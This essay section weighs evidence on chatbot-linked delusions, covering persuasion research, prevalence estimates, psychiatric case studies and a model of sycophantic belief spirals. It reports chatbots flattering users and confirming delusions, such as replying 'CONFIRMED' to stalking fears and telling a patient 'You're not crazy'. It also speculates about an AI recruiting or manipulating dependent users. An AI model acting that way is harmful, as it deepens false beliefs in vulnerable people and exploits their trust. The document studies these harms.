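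Alexander's account therefore counts mainly against the claim that the people affected are not a special few. He grants that chatbots made many of them worse, and he does not discuss what an AI system could do if it were trying to manipulate people. His account also does not rule out that AI could recruit enough people to matter. Millions of people with private theories and nobody to discuss them with might be good candidates for recruitment.

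### Why minds are hard to change

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are not easily fooled and that mass persuasion nearly always fails, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers.

Mercier's theoretical argument comes from evolution. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If our ancestors had lost more than they gained by listening to each other, they would have evolved to stop listening. People must therefore be fairly good at checking what others tell them, an ability he calls "open vigilance".

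He also rejects the common belief that tired or distracted people will accept anything. He notes that chimpanzees usually ignore a human who points to something useful. Our ancestors were probably just as suspicious, and became more open only as they got better at judging what they heard. If so, impaired judgement should make people fall back on what they already think and become more stubborn, so manipulation would be a poor way to change anyone's mind.

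Mercier's favourite evidence in Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think* is the failure of brainwashing. Chinese captors deprived American prisoners of sleep and abused them during the Korean War, but only 23 of about 4,400 prisoners, or roughly 0.5 percent, chose to go to China afterwards. Newspapers took this as proof that brainwashing worked. Mercier doubts that even those 23 were converts, because they had collaborated in the camps and could expect a court martial at home.

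He accepts that people hold many false beliefs, but thinks they adopt them because the content appeals to them, not because someone persuaded them skilfully. He adds that most such beliefs have little effect on what people do. For example, most of those who accused Hillary Clinton's aides of abusing children in a pizza restaurant at most left the restaurant a one-star review.

Brooks's case supports half of this argument. He had always felt destined for something greater, and ChatGPT's story appealed to that feeling, so Mercier could say that it met a demand. But Brooks also acted on the story. Mercier told the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2024 that people who really believe in a powerful conspiracy are afraid of it, unlike most conspiracy theorists, who talk about theirs freely. Brooks was peeking through his curtains before he left the house. ChatGPT left him with more than the idle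 belief that Mercier thinks most misinformation produces.

The literature review that found the best support for inoculation comes to a similar view of persuasion by a different route. It gathers experiments on well-known techniques of influence, and most of the effects are small:

- **Foot in the door.** The persuader asks for something small before asking for something bigger. The average correlation with compliance is about 0.15 to 0.17, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect one. That explains 2 to 3 percent of the variation in whether people comply. Beaman and colleagues found that nearly half of the studies they pooled showed no effect or the opposite one.
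- **Door in the face.** The persuader first asks for something so large that the person refuses. In a recent replication this raised compliance from 34 to 51 percent. But Feeley and colleagues, who pooled many such studies, found that people agreed more often without being significantly more likely to do what they had agreed to.
- **Flattery.** In Gordon's analysis of 69 studies, people liked those who flattered them, but the flatterers did not reliably get anything out of it.
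- **Political advertising.** Coppock and colleagues analysed 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

Targeting people by personality seems to add little to persuasion. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claiming it could target voters this way, but later admitted that it had not used the method in Donald Trump's campaign. Researchers at MIT found in 2023 that targeted messages had an advantage of about 14 percent, roughly as large as the statistical uncertainty.

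The evidence on cults is poor. Robert Lifton based his influential account of "thought reform" on interviews with 40 people, without a control group. In 1987 the American Psychological Association refused to endorse a report on coercive persuasion because it lacked scientific rigour. Nobody has properly measured the power of cults, so it could still be large. This is a problem for the sceptics, because months of immersion in a closed group resemble a delusional spiral far more than an advertisement does.

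Social pressure is an exception to the pattern of small effects. Asch's conformity results have held up, and so have Stanley Milgram's, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks. About 44 percent obeyed to the end across 21 versions of the experiment. In one version, two other people refused to continue, and obedience dropped from 65 to 10 percent. These results fit better with Alexander's view that people depend on those around them than with Mercier's view that people check what they hear. Both men reach sceptical conclusions despite their nearly opposite views of human nature, but Alexander's view leaves more room for a chatbot to do damage if someone comes to depend on it for company.

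The review concludes that hyper-persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat at this point, and that an AI system could not easily rely on it. If that is right, it weakens both the lower-bound argument and the claim that whole populations are at risk, at least if that means shifting majority opinion. It does not affect whether chatbots caused the known delusions, or who the affected users were.

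### Limited time

Nearly all of this research tested people who spent very little time with a persuader. A typical experiment on compliance consists of one or two requests, and a political advertisement is over in a minute. Newer work on chatbots has the same limit. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, complain that most of it measures short-term changes in attitude by surveying people before and after a conversation. None of these studies tested anything like a companion that is available at all hours for months.

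Mercier's own view also depends on how much time people spend with a persuader. When 80,000 Hours asked him about AI, he answered that attention is scarce. The internet already holds more articles than anyone will read, so he thought a machine that wrote another thousand would change nothing. He agreed that long personal conversations are different. Canvassers who spent 20 minutes talking to people at home about transgender rights had a small but noticeable effect on their attitudes, and Mercier thought that many such conversations could add up to a large social change. But he found it "hard to imagine how you can scale it up".

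Chatbots are an obvious way to scale up this kind of persuasion. Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, as long as 900 visits from a canvasser, and he was paying attention throughout. Mercier writes in Reason that changing someone's mind takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". A chatbot that has helped someone at work every day for a year may well have earned that trust and shown that expertise.

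Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, disputes Mercier's conclusion using the theory of epistemic vigilance, which Mercier also draws on. He proposes that the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them features that get past people's normal checks, without anyone intending to deceive. In an early result that fits this hypothesis, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that people are not inherently better at resisting AI that misleads them than AI that informs them. *Book Review*, on the blog Traditions of Conflict, agrees with Mercier that people resist new ideas, but says he underestimates self-interested deception even among humans.

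More time does not always help the persuader, though. People's liking for something new tends to peak after 10 to 20 exposures and then fall, and a persuasive message also becomes less effective if they hear it too often. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can vary its message, but a daily user also has more chances to notice its mistakes.

Mercier has another objection that does not depend on time. People often learn of an idea from someone who read about it first, so an idea spreads only if others find it convincing too. An argument that an AI system has tailored to one person may not convince that person's friends. Brooks's friends did get excited about chronoarithmics, but almost all the experts he wrote to ignored him. Reaching large numbers of people directly is also still difficult. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research in which chatbots persuaded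 voters as well as traditional campaigning did and at a lower cost per voter, but traditional methods were easier to scale.

The research on persuasion is more reassuring about elections than about someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for months. The literature review similarly concludes that dependence on AI companions is more dangerous than any single attempt at persuasion. It found no studies on whether family or friends can talk someone out of a belief that a chatbot keeps reinforcing.

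## How many users are affected

The figures quoted in this dispute range from a few hundred cases in total to more than half a million users a week. They don't contradict each other, because they measure different things.

### A survey of friends and relatives

The most direct attempt at a yearly rate is Scott Alexander's survey of his readers at Astral Codex Ten. He asked them to take it without saying what it was about, so that people with a story to tell would be no more likely to answer. He got 4,156 responses. The main question was whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of "AI psychosis". About 1.7 percent said yes, and a few of them knew of more than one case, so they reported 77 cases in all.

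To estimate how many people his readers were reporting on, Alexander assumed that each reader had about 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends. That gives 623,400 people and a rate of about 1 in 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for roughly a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

Alexander tested the assumption of 150 contacts by asking the same readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. The method gave 0.3 percent for twins and 1.2 percent for Michaels, against known rates of 0.4 and 1.3 percent, so the number of contacts is probably about right. The test is less informative about whether readers know of their friends' delusions, because people don't hide their names as they might hide a delusion. Alexander accepts that his figure covers only cases that friends would notice.

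Other errors could make the estimate too high. ChatGPT had been available for well over a year, so some of the 77 cases may have been older. Readers who had heard of "AI psychosis" may also have blamed a chatbot for a breakdown that had nothing to do with it.

Alexander then asked for descriptions of the cases, and 66 were clear enough to classify. He set aside six that didn't seem psychotic, such as people who treated an AI as a romantic partner, and sorted the other 60:

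- 19 already had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another psychotic illness.
- 19 had a major risk factor, such as the use of drugs that can bring on psychosis or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- 16 had no known risk factor and had picked up strange ideas but otherwise stayed mostly normal.
- 6 had no known risk factor and became fully psychotic.

If only the last group counts, the rate falls tenfold, to 1 in 100,000 a year. That figure is very uncertain because it rests on only six cases. Allowing for chance alone, the expected number in a survey like this could be anywhere from about two to thirteen. "No known risk factor" also means only that the reader didn't mention one, and people often don't know their friends' family history.

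The strict definition also fits the question of manipulation poorly, because it leaves out the 16 people who took on strange beliefs without becoming ill. Allan Brooks, whose therapist did not think he was psychotic, might well have been one of them. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can give a false belief to a person who wasn't ill should count both groups without a known risk factor. Together they make up 22 of the 60, or about 1 in 27,000 a year at Alexander's rounded rate.

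### What the companies see

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates from the company's own traffic that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people.

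This figure covers users who seem unwell for any reason. It would include a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and tells ChatGPT about the voices he hears, even if ChatGPT responds perfectly. At 0.07 percent, it is well below the share of the general population with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are sicker than other people. It may also miss people like Brooks, because OpenAI treats an isolated delusion as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania.

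Some of the 560,000 are probably false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, and a test catches every patient but also wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 1,000. Among 10 million people, the test would flag all 1,000 patients and about 10,000 healthy people. Similarly, a detector that wrongly flagged 7 in 10,000 ChatGPT users would produce OpenAI's entire figure even if no users were ill. The company says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

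OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new rate for psychosis or mania. At the old rate, the weekly number would be about 630,000 users.

Anthropic researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). To protect users' privacy, they used AI models to read the conversations. One model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. One scale, "reality distortion potential", rated the potential for a conversation to leave the user with false beliefs. The model graded 0.076 percent of conversations as severe on this scale, or about 1 in 1,300.

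In some of these conversations, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring to stalk them. In others, it assured people that they were prophets or gods. But the severe grade also covers made-up information, which may have nothing to do with delusions. Across moderate and severe conversations together, the most common subject of distortion was what another person was thinking or feeling. Telling a user that her ex-boyfriend is clearly a narcissist may do harm, but believing it wouldn't make her delusional in the psychiatric sense.

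The researchers also found signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. They think the true rate is higher, because someone who acts on bad advice often doesn't return to the chat to report it. But the grading was fairly loose. The model's grade was within one step of a human's in more than 95 percent of test cases, so the model could rate a conversation severe when a person would rate it moderate. Because severe conversations are so rare, a few such errors would noticeably change their rate.

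Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations on which users had sent feedback. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential to mislead or disempower the user seemed to rise. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people sending feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits what OpenAI learned from its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

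### The cases people report

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collects individual cases. Its staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums and send questionnaires to victims or their friends and relatives, according to The Logic, which reported more than 240 cases. Chandra and colleagues report almost 300 cases, and at least 14 deaths linked to serious delusional spirals. The group's founder, Etienne Brisson, spoke of 350 cases in Futurism's *Crunching Numbers*. By May 2026 the group had 414 cases from 31 countries, according to a BBC report cited in Asia Business Daily's *Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife*.

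The total depends on how hard the volunteers look and how many people have heard of the group, so its growth doesn't show that delusional spirals are becoming more common. The total is also probably far too low. If Alexander's loose rate held for 800 million users, there would be 80,000 cases a year, and the group would have found about one in 200 of them.

### Why the figures can't be compared

| Source | What it counts | Among whom | Period | Result |
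| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose | Cases that friends noticed and linked to a chatbot | Readers and people close to them | About a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict | Full psychosis with no known risk factor | The same people | About a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| OpenAI | People with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users | One week | 7 in 10,000 |
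| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude conversations | About a week | 7.6 in 10,000 |
| Asia Business Daily | Cases known to the Human Line Project | Anyone the group hears about | Total by May 2026 | 414 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results look almost identical only by coincidence. OpenAI estimated how many people seem unwell, while Anthropic estimated how many conversations contain replies that could mislead someone. A chatbot can give a sensible answer to a psychotic user and a misleading one to a user who is well.

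Counting conversations also gives more weight to users who start new chats often. A user who spends three weeks in one chat adds one conversation to the total, while a user who opens a new chat every morning to ask about the same conspiracy adds one a day. So nobody can convert 1 in 1,300 conversations into a number of users without knowing how the bad conversations are spread among users.

OpenAI's weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would also be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million. The actual total must be between these two figures.

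Alexander's 623,400 contacts include people who never use chatbots, so the rate among users should be somewhat higher than his estimate. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that also suggests cases are rare, but it looked at patients of one large medical centre, who aren't a sample of the public.

### How many cases would happen anyway

Every year some people develop psychosis for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and many of them now use chatbots. To estimate how many such coincidences occur, suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. This round number is only illustrative. Real rates vary widely with age and place, and the results below scale in proportion to the rate used.

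Among 800 million users, that rate gives 200,000 new cases a year, or nearly 4,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mind. Not all of these would come to public attention as chatbot cases, because many of the people would use ChatGPT only for things like recipes or homework. But if one in ten talked to it at length about what was happening to them, there would still be 20,000 cases a year in which a chatbot appeared to have caused the illness.

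Alexander's strict rate implies 8,000 cases a year among the same 800 million people. All of them could be coincidences if friends blamed the chatbot in only one in 25 of the cases that would have occurred anyway. This is plausible because a person in the early stages of psychosis may withdraw from friends and look for someone who will listen to a strange new idea, so heavy chatbot use can be a result of the illness. The Human Line Project's 414 cases are an even smaller fraction of the cases expected by coincidence, so the number of reported cases doesn't show whether chatbots cause psychosis.

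Coincidence explains less of the looser estimate, which implies 80,000 cases a year. If Alexander's 60 cases are typical, about a quarter of those would be people with odd new beliefs who are otherwise well. Statistics on psychotic disorders don't include such people, so there is no background rate to subtract. Nearly a third of the 80,000 would already have had a psychotic illness, and rates of new illness don't show whether the chatbot made their illness worse.

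Coincidence can explain why a man became deluded in a month when he was using ChatGPT, but not why ChatGPT assured him that his delusion was real. The chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed are better evidence of a chatbot's influence than any of these counts, even though the logs come from only 19 people.

The calculation should make sceptics cautious as well. If chatbots caused 8,000 extra cases of psychosis a year, the total would rise by 4 percent, from 200,000 to 208,000. Spread over many countries, that increase would be very hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between places and years. Hospitals would probably notice if chatbots doubled the rate of psychosis, but they could easily miss an increase this small, even though it would seriously harm thousands of people.

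### What a low rate implies

If population-scale risk means that many people come to harm, the risk can be serious even when the rate is low. Alexander's two estimates imply between 8,000 and 80,000 cases a year among 800 million users. Even if half of these were coincidences, thousands would remain, and chatbots have gained users since. The sceptics are right that any one user is very unlikely to be affected, but this doesn't show that the total is small. Their best argument for a small total is that chatbots merely happened to be present in most of the cases.

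The lower-bound argument gives almost no reason to expect chatbots to shift majority opinion, even if the bound is correct. On the survey's figures, it establishes that at least about one person in 10,000 is affected each year. An election won by a single percentage point has a margin a hundred times as large.

These counts give no reason to rule out manipulation of whole populations either. The chatbots in these cases weren't trying to spread any particular belief, and none of the counts would include a user whose views on taxes or immigration had shifted slightly. Milder effects may also be much more common than delusions. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Most of that concerns private life, but it suggests that counts of the worst cases understate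 how often people let a chatbot make judgments for them.

For recruitment, the number and kind of people affected matter more than the rate. A few thousand users scattered across the world, each with a different delusion, may be of no use to a persuader unless it can find and direct them. Emotional attachment may be a better measure than delusions, because someone who is attached to a chatbot but otherwise well would probably be more capable of carrying out a request from it than someone in the middle of a psychotic episode. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is about 1.2 million people and twice as many as show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

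## Whether the affected users were already vulnerable

Scott Alexander counted 6 cases in 60 with full psychosis and no known risk factor, but he relied on what friends happened to know. Psychiatrists ask patients about their medical history, so their records should be a better guide to who is affected.

### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed that more patients were arriving with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of all 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, and published the results in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026. They looked for words connected with AI and kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, as Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, explains for the Russian science magazine N + 1. This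 left 73 people with a median age of 32, about two-thirds of them men. The researchers divided them by the part AI had played:

- 28 had what the study calls AI psychosis, meaning that using a chatbot had made their symptoms worse.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but nothing in their records showed that they had used a chatbot.
- 17 had used a chatbot for something unrelated to their illness, such as finding recipes.

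The first group made up 0.013 percent of everyone treated. This figure is probably too low, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had written about AI, and few clinicians would have thought to ask in 2023. It is also a share of all mental health patients, including those treated for depression or anxiety, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot plays a part when someone becomes psychotic.

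The researchers also judged what the chatbot had done in each of the 28 cases. In 18 (64 percent), it was an "amplifier" that strengthened symptoms the patient already had. In six it was the object of the delusion, and in one it had helped the patient write a harmful story over many exchanges. Only three were "catalyst" cases, in which the chatbot brought on new symptoms in someone who had been well.

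This supports the sceptics' view that chatbots mostly worsen illness and seldom start it. But as Psychiatric News points out, all the patients came from one medical centre, and nobody has clinically validated the rating system. To tell whether a chatbot started an illness or worsened it, a psychiatrist has to know how the patient was before the chats began, but usually meets the patient only afterwards. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, says in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that it may be hard to tell in a single case whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already emerging.

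Twenty-four of the 28 cases (86 percent) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, its notably sycophantic model, in May 2024, although the months after the release make up only 57 percent of the study period. We would expect this pattern if sycophancy caused the harm. However, chatbots gained many users in those months and clinicians heard much more about the problem, so the number of recorded cases would probably have risen anyway. Also, only about half of the 28 patients were known to have used ChatGPT.

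### What a first episode shows

Of the 28 patients whose symptoms a chatbot had worsened, 17 (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI without recorded chatbot use and 3 of the 17 who had used a chatbot harmlessly. The patients in the first group were also younger than the others.

People who worry about chatbots can fairly say that these 17 had never been psychotic before. A company that barred everyone with a diagnosis of psychosis from using its chatbot would have let all of them in. This doesn't mean they had been entirely well, since the 28 patients had about as much history of psychiatric hospital stays, medication and suicide attempts as the other two groups. (With groups this small, the study could have detected only large differences.)

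Sceptics can answer that psychosis usually starts before a doctor sees it, and that the patients turned to chatbots because they were already becoming ill. Schizophrenia and related disorders follow a *prodrome*, a period of mild symptoms and declining function that usually comes between the late teens and the mid-twenties. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage find what is happening to them confusing and are "hungry for answers".

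The study's figures support the sceptics. Seventeen patients were in a first episode but only three cases were catalyst cases, so in at least 14 of the first episodes the researchers did not think that a chatbot had made a healthy person ill. The high share of first episodes may also be partly because doctors probably ask more about the preceding weeks when a patient is psychotic for the first time than when a patient is on a sixth admission.

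But many people with prodromal symptoms never become psychotic. If a chatbot pushes someone into psychosis who would otherwise have recovered, it has caused the psychosis, even if the person was predisposed and the chatbot is accurately described as an "amplifier". To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to follow people with the same early symptoms and compare those who used chatbots heavily with those who didn't. Bergson and colleagues had no such comparison. Their study makes it unlikely that chatbots often drive perfectly healthy people into hospital, but it doesn't show how many of the 28 would have ended up there anyway.

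### What a careful history turns up

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describe a patient, Ms. A, whose chat logs they could read. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work and had never been psychotic or manic. After 36 hours awake on call, she started using GPT-4o, partly for everyday tasks and partly to learn whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

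She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" her brother and telling it to use "magical realism energy". At first it warned her that it could never replace him and that nobody could download a full consciousness. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her "You're not crazy" and "You're at the edge of something". A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could talk to her brother. Her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

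A newspaper could truthfully have reported this as the story of a healthcare worker with no history of psychosis. Her doctors also knew that she had depression and anxiety, took a prescription stimulant for ADHD, had barely slept and described herself as prone to "magical thinking". Pierre and colleagues suspect that many of the people in press reports had similar risk factors which nobody looked for. Their list of possibilities includes:

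- mild or undiagnosed psychotic or mood disorders, and a family history of psychosis
- recent stress or trauma, and lack of sleep
- cannabis, prescription stimulants and even caffeine
- belief in the paranormal or the mystical
- a tendency to be impressed by statements that sound profound but mean nothing
- a willingness to suspend disbelief or to play along with a fantasy.

This is good clinical advice, but it doesn't test the sceptical argument well. Nearly every adult has at some time been short of sleep, under stress or drinking a lot of coffee, so a doctor who goes through the list after a breakdown will almost always find something. A better test would be whether such factors are more common among people who spiral into delusions than among equally heavy users who don't, which a case report can't show. A second published case, *Machine Madness* (2025), has the same problem, because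 the patient, who often used AI at work, also had a drug-induced psychosis.

Pierre and colleagues are undecided about how much the chatbot contributed. Ms. A's delusions returned three months after she left hospital. She had stopped the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and her long conversations with ChatGPT, and recently lost sleep while travelling. ChatGPT was now running a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. That suggests she could become psychotic without a flattering chatbot. But Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs of the first episode that GPT-4o had helped to form her delusions, and had not merely featured in them as a radio might.

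Treyger and colleagues collected a larger but less detailed set of cases for RAND. About half of the 49 people in it had previous mental health conditions, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. In the report's key findings, Treyger and colleagues write that most had earlier "mental health conditions or delusions", and that a minority may have had no earlier mental health concerns. Both accounts can be true if some of the 49 had earlier delusions that were never diagnosed.

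Depression and anxiety are so common that many in any group of 49 adults would have had one or the other, and neither would lead most people to expect a psychotic episode. Counting them may therefore make the 49 users look more vulnerable than they were. Published accounts can also make users look less vulnerable than they were. The expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) warns that media reports may leave out a family history of delusions or schizophrenia. Researchers whose work Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) summarises concede that nobody can yet tell which of the reported people had risk factors beforehand. The 49 cases therefore support little more than the conclusion that affected users were often, but apparently not always, already vulnerable.

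### How many people are predisposed

Psychiatrists increasingly treat psychotic symptoms as a continuum. It runs from mild experiences that many people have, such as briefly hearing a voice or dwelling on an odd belief, to rare, severe symptoms, such as voices that constantly give orders. If this is right, no sharp line separates vulnerable people from everyone else, and the size of the vulnerable group depends on where one sets the cutoff.

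Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. Participants filled in a standard screening questionnaire that lists 21 unusual experiences and asks how distressing each one was. Of the 952 who gave usable answers, 267 (28 percent) scored above a cutoff for elevated risk of psychosis. That is many times the share of people who ever develop a psychotic disorder. A high score means that a clinician who examined the person would be more likely to find a real risk, but it is not a diagnosis.

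The two groups were equally likely to have tried generative AI, but those at elevated risk used it more intensively. Among users, 22 percent of them turned to a chatbot several times a day, against 10 percent of the low-risk group. Nearly half (46 percent) regarded AI as a therapist, against 22 percent, and half regarded it as a friend, against 29 percent. Buck and Maheux also asked about beliefs that resemble common delusions:

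| Belief | Elevated risk (241 users) | Low risk (605 users) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can reveal that I am special, unique or powerful | 28% | 9% |
| AI has shown me that others are trying to control what I do | 25% | 6% |
| AI tells me things that only I can understand | 25% | 8% |
| I have found secret truths about the world through AI | 18% | 4% |
| Powerful people are using AI to try to control the world | 31% | 15% |

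Every belief was more common in the group at elevated risk, as the sceptics would predict. But the low-risk group was so much larger that it included 53 of the 121 people who thought AI could reveal how special they were. Not all of the answers are worrying. Many mentally healthy people think AI companies want to control the world, and a user might feel that a chatbot "understands" her in a special way because it remembers her dog's name.

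The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether unusual experiences lead people to use chatbots heavily or heavy use causes the experiences. Some of the link probably exists because people who report unusual experiences on one questionnaire are likely to report them on another. The participants came from a website that pays people to take surveys, and they may spend more time online than other young adults.

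Even so, the 28 percent figure suggests that a broad definition would put 2,800 of every 10,000 young adults in the predisposed group. Alexander's looser estimate was about one case a year among 10,000 people of all ages. If the rate among young adults were similar and every case came from the predisposed group, 2,799 of the 2,800 would still go a year without a delusional spiral that their friends noticed. We therefore learn very little about who will be affected from knowing who is predisposed in this sense.

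Sceptics could use a stricter definition of vulnerability and count only people with a diagnosed psychotic illness. That group is small enough to be reassuring, but it excludes Allan Brooks and the 17 Vanderbilt patients in a first episode. A definition broad enough to include them also covers a large part of the public. The sceptical argument works only if nearly all the victims belong to a small group, and so far nobody has identified one.

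### A spiral without any predisposition

Chandra and colleagues give an example of how their simulated user, who is perfectly rational, can spiral. She is wondering whether vaccines are dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out thinking both answers equally likely. In each round the bot privately looks at two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of suggesting safety and a 40 percent chance of suggesting danger. A sycophantic bot then reports a fact that supports what she has just said, or makes one up if neither does. She assumes the reply is a true fact picked at random.

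Suppose she says "dangerous", and the bot tells her about a severe allergic reaction. She knows that a fact suggesting danger would turn up 60 percent of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40 percent of the time if they were safe. That ratio of 1.5 moves her odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, so she is 60 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous. This makes her more likely to say "dangerous" in the next round. If she does, the bot confirms it again and she reaches 69 percent, then 77 after another such round. If she happens to say "safe" instead, the bot supports that and her confidence that vaccines are dangerous falls back a step. But the more confident she becomes, the less often this happens. When she is 90 percent sure, a fully sycophantic bot will confirm the false belief nine times out of ten.

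An impartial bot breaks the loop because six in ten of its facts point to safety, whatever the user says. To become 99 percent sure of the false answer, she would have to see twelve more misleading facts than facts that point to safety. The chance of that ever happening is (2/3)¹², or less than 1 percent.

The same arithmetic shows why it isn't enough to stop the bot from lying. When she says "dangerous", a sycophantic bot that must tell the truth can still agree with her if either of its two facts suggests danger. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent, although only 40 percent of all facts do. If every reply is selected this way, her belief at first tends to move towards the truth. Once she is more than about 71 percent sure of the false answer, it tends to move further away. A short run of bad luck early on can take her past that point.

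Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be flattering her and tries to work out how often it does so. She is safer with a bot that flatters her often than with one that does so moderately. When 60 percent or more of the replies are sycophantic, she increasingly notices the pattern and stops trusting the bot. At 50 percent or below, the spirals remain significantly more common than with an impartial bot. A bot that flatters her using only true facts is even harder to catch. Real people sometimes keep trusting a flatterer they have caught. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was being sycophantic but went on believing it, and Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users welcomed the flattery.

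The paper treats its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, so that if even she is vulnerable, ordinary people must be too. That follows if they differ from her only in how well they reason, but their circumstances differ too. The simulated user has only one source of information, with no friends to ask and no way to look anything up, and she treats each reply as fresh evidence. An ordinary person who reasons much worse but can ask a sister with a medical degree might be safer.

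The result also depends heavily on the user starting at 50 percent. If she started with odds of a million to one against the claim, which is generous for the claim that an amateur has broken the world's encryption, she would need about 34 more confirmations than disconfirmations to reach even odds. More importantly, she would almost never voice the claim, so the sycophantic bot would spend the conversation agreeing that it was absurd. The model's user therefore has something like a predisposition after all, since she takes the false idea seriously before the bot has told her anything about it.

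A sceptical starting point may protect people less in real conversations than it does in the model. Brooks started with a question about pi, not a claim about encryption, and each later idea was only a little stranger than the one before. The model follows a single fixed question, so it can't represent this drift. A version in which the question could change might show less protection.

The model proves that such a spiral is possible but doesn't measure how often one happens. In the model, half of all conversations with a fully sycophantic bot spiral, but that figure follows from the starting belief, the strength of each fact and the number of rounds, all of which the researchers chose. If that figure held for the public, spirals would be common among heavy users of GPT-4o, and Alexander's survey suggests that they are rare. Most people must get a lot of protection from things the model leaves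 out, such as other people, other sources and a lack of interest in discussing one idea with a chatbot for 100 rounds.

### Vulnerability that comes and goes

Several of those protections can disappear for a while. Stephan Taylor, who chairs the University of Michigan's psychiatry department, explains in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* that psychosis often starts when something happens to a person with an underlying vulnerability, such as trying a strong drug for the first time, a breakup or a sudden death. The same person might have used a chatbot safely a month earlier. Taylor's examples are ordinary events. Among Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for a first psychosis, 22 percent ask generative AI for mental health advice.

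Ms. A's history fits this pattern. She had two episodes of delusion, both after losing sleep. Between them she talked to ChatGPT at length, apparently without becoming deluded, so heavy chatbot use alone was evidently not enough to cause her delusions. Her medication changed as well as her sleep, so it is unclear whether sleep made the difference.

The amount of use probably also matters. Joseph Pierre, who treated cases like hers, says in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* that trouble is more likely in people with existing mental health problems. He says that people without them who run into trouble have typically been using chatbots "for hours and hours on end", often instead of seeing other people, sleeping or eating. The expert in the Harvard Gazette interview also associates harm with conversations of thousands of messages, and with users who believe the chatbot is conscious. Neither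 has figures for how much each factor adds. Buck and Maheux found that people at elevated risk opened more conversations a day but didn't have longer sessions, so hours alone may not be enough to define "heavy use".

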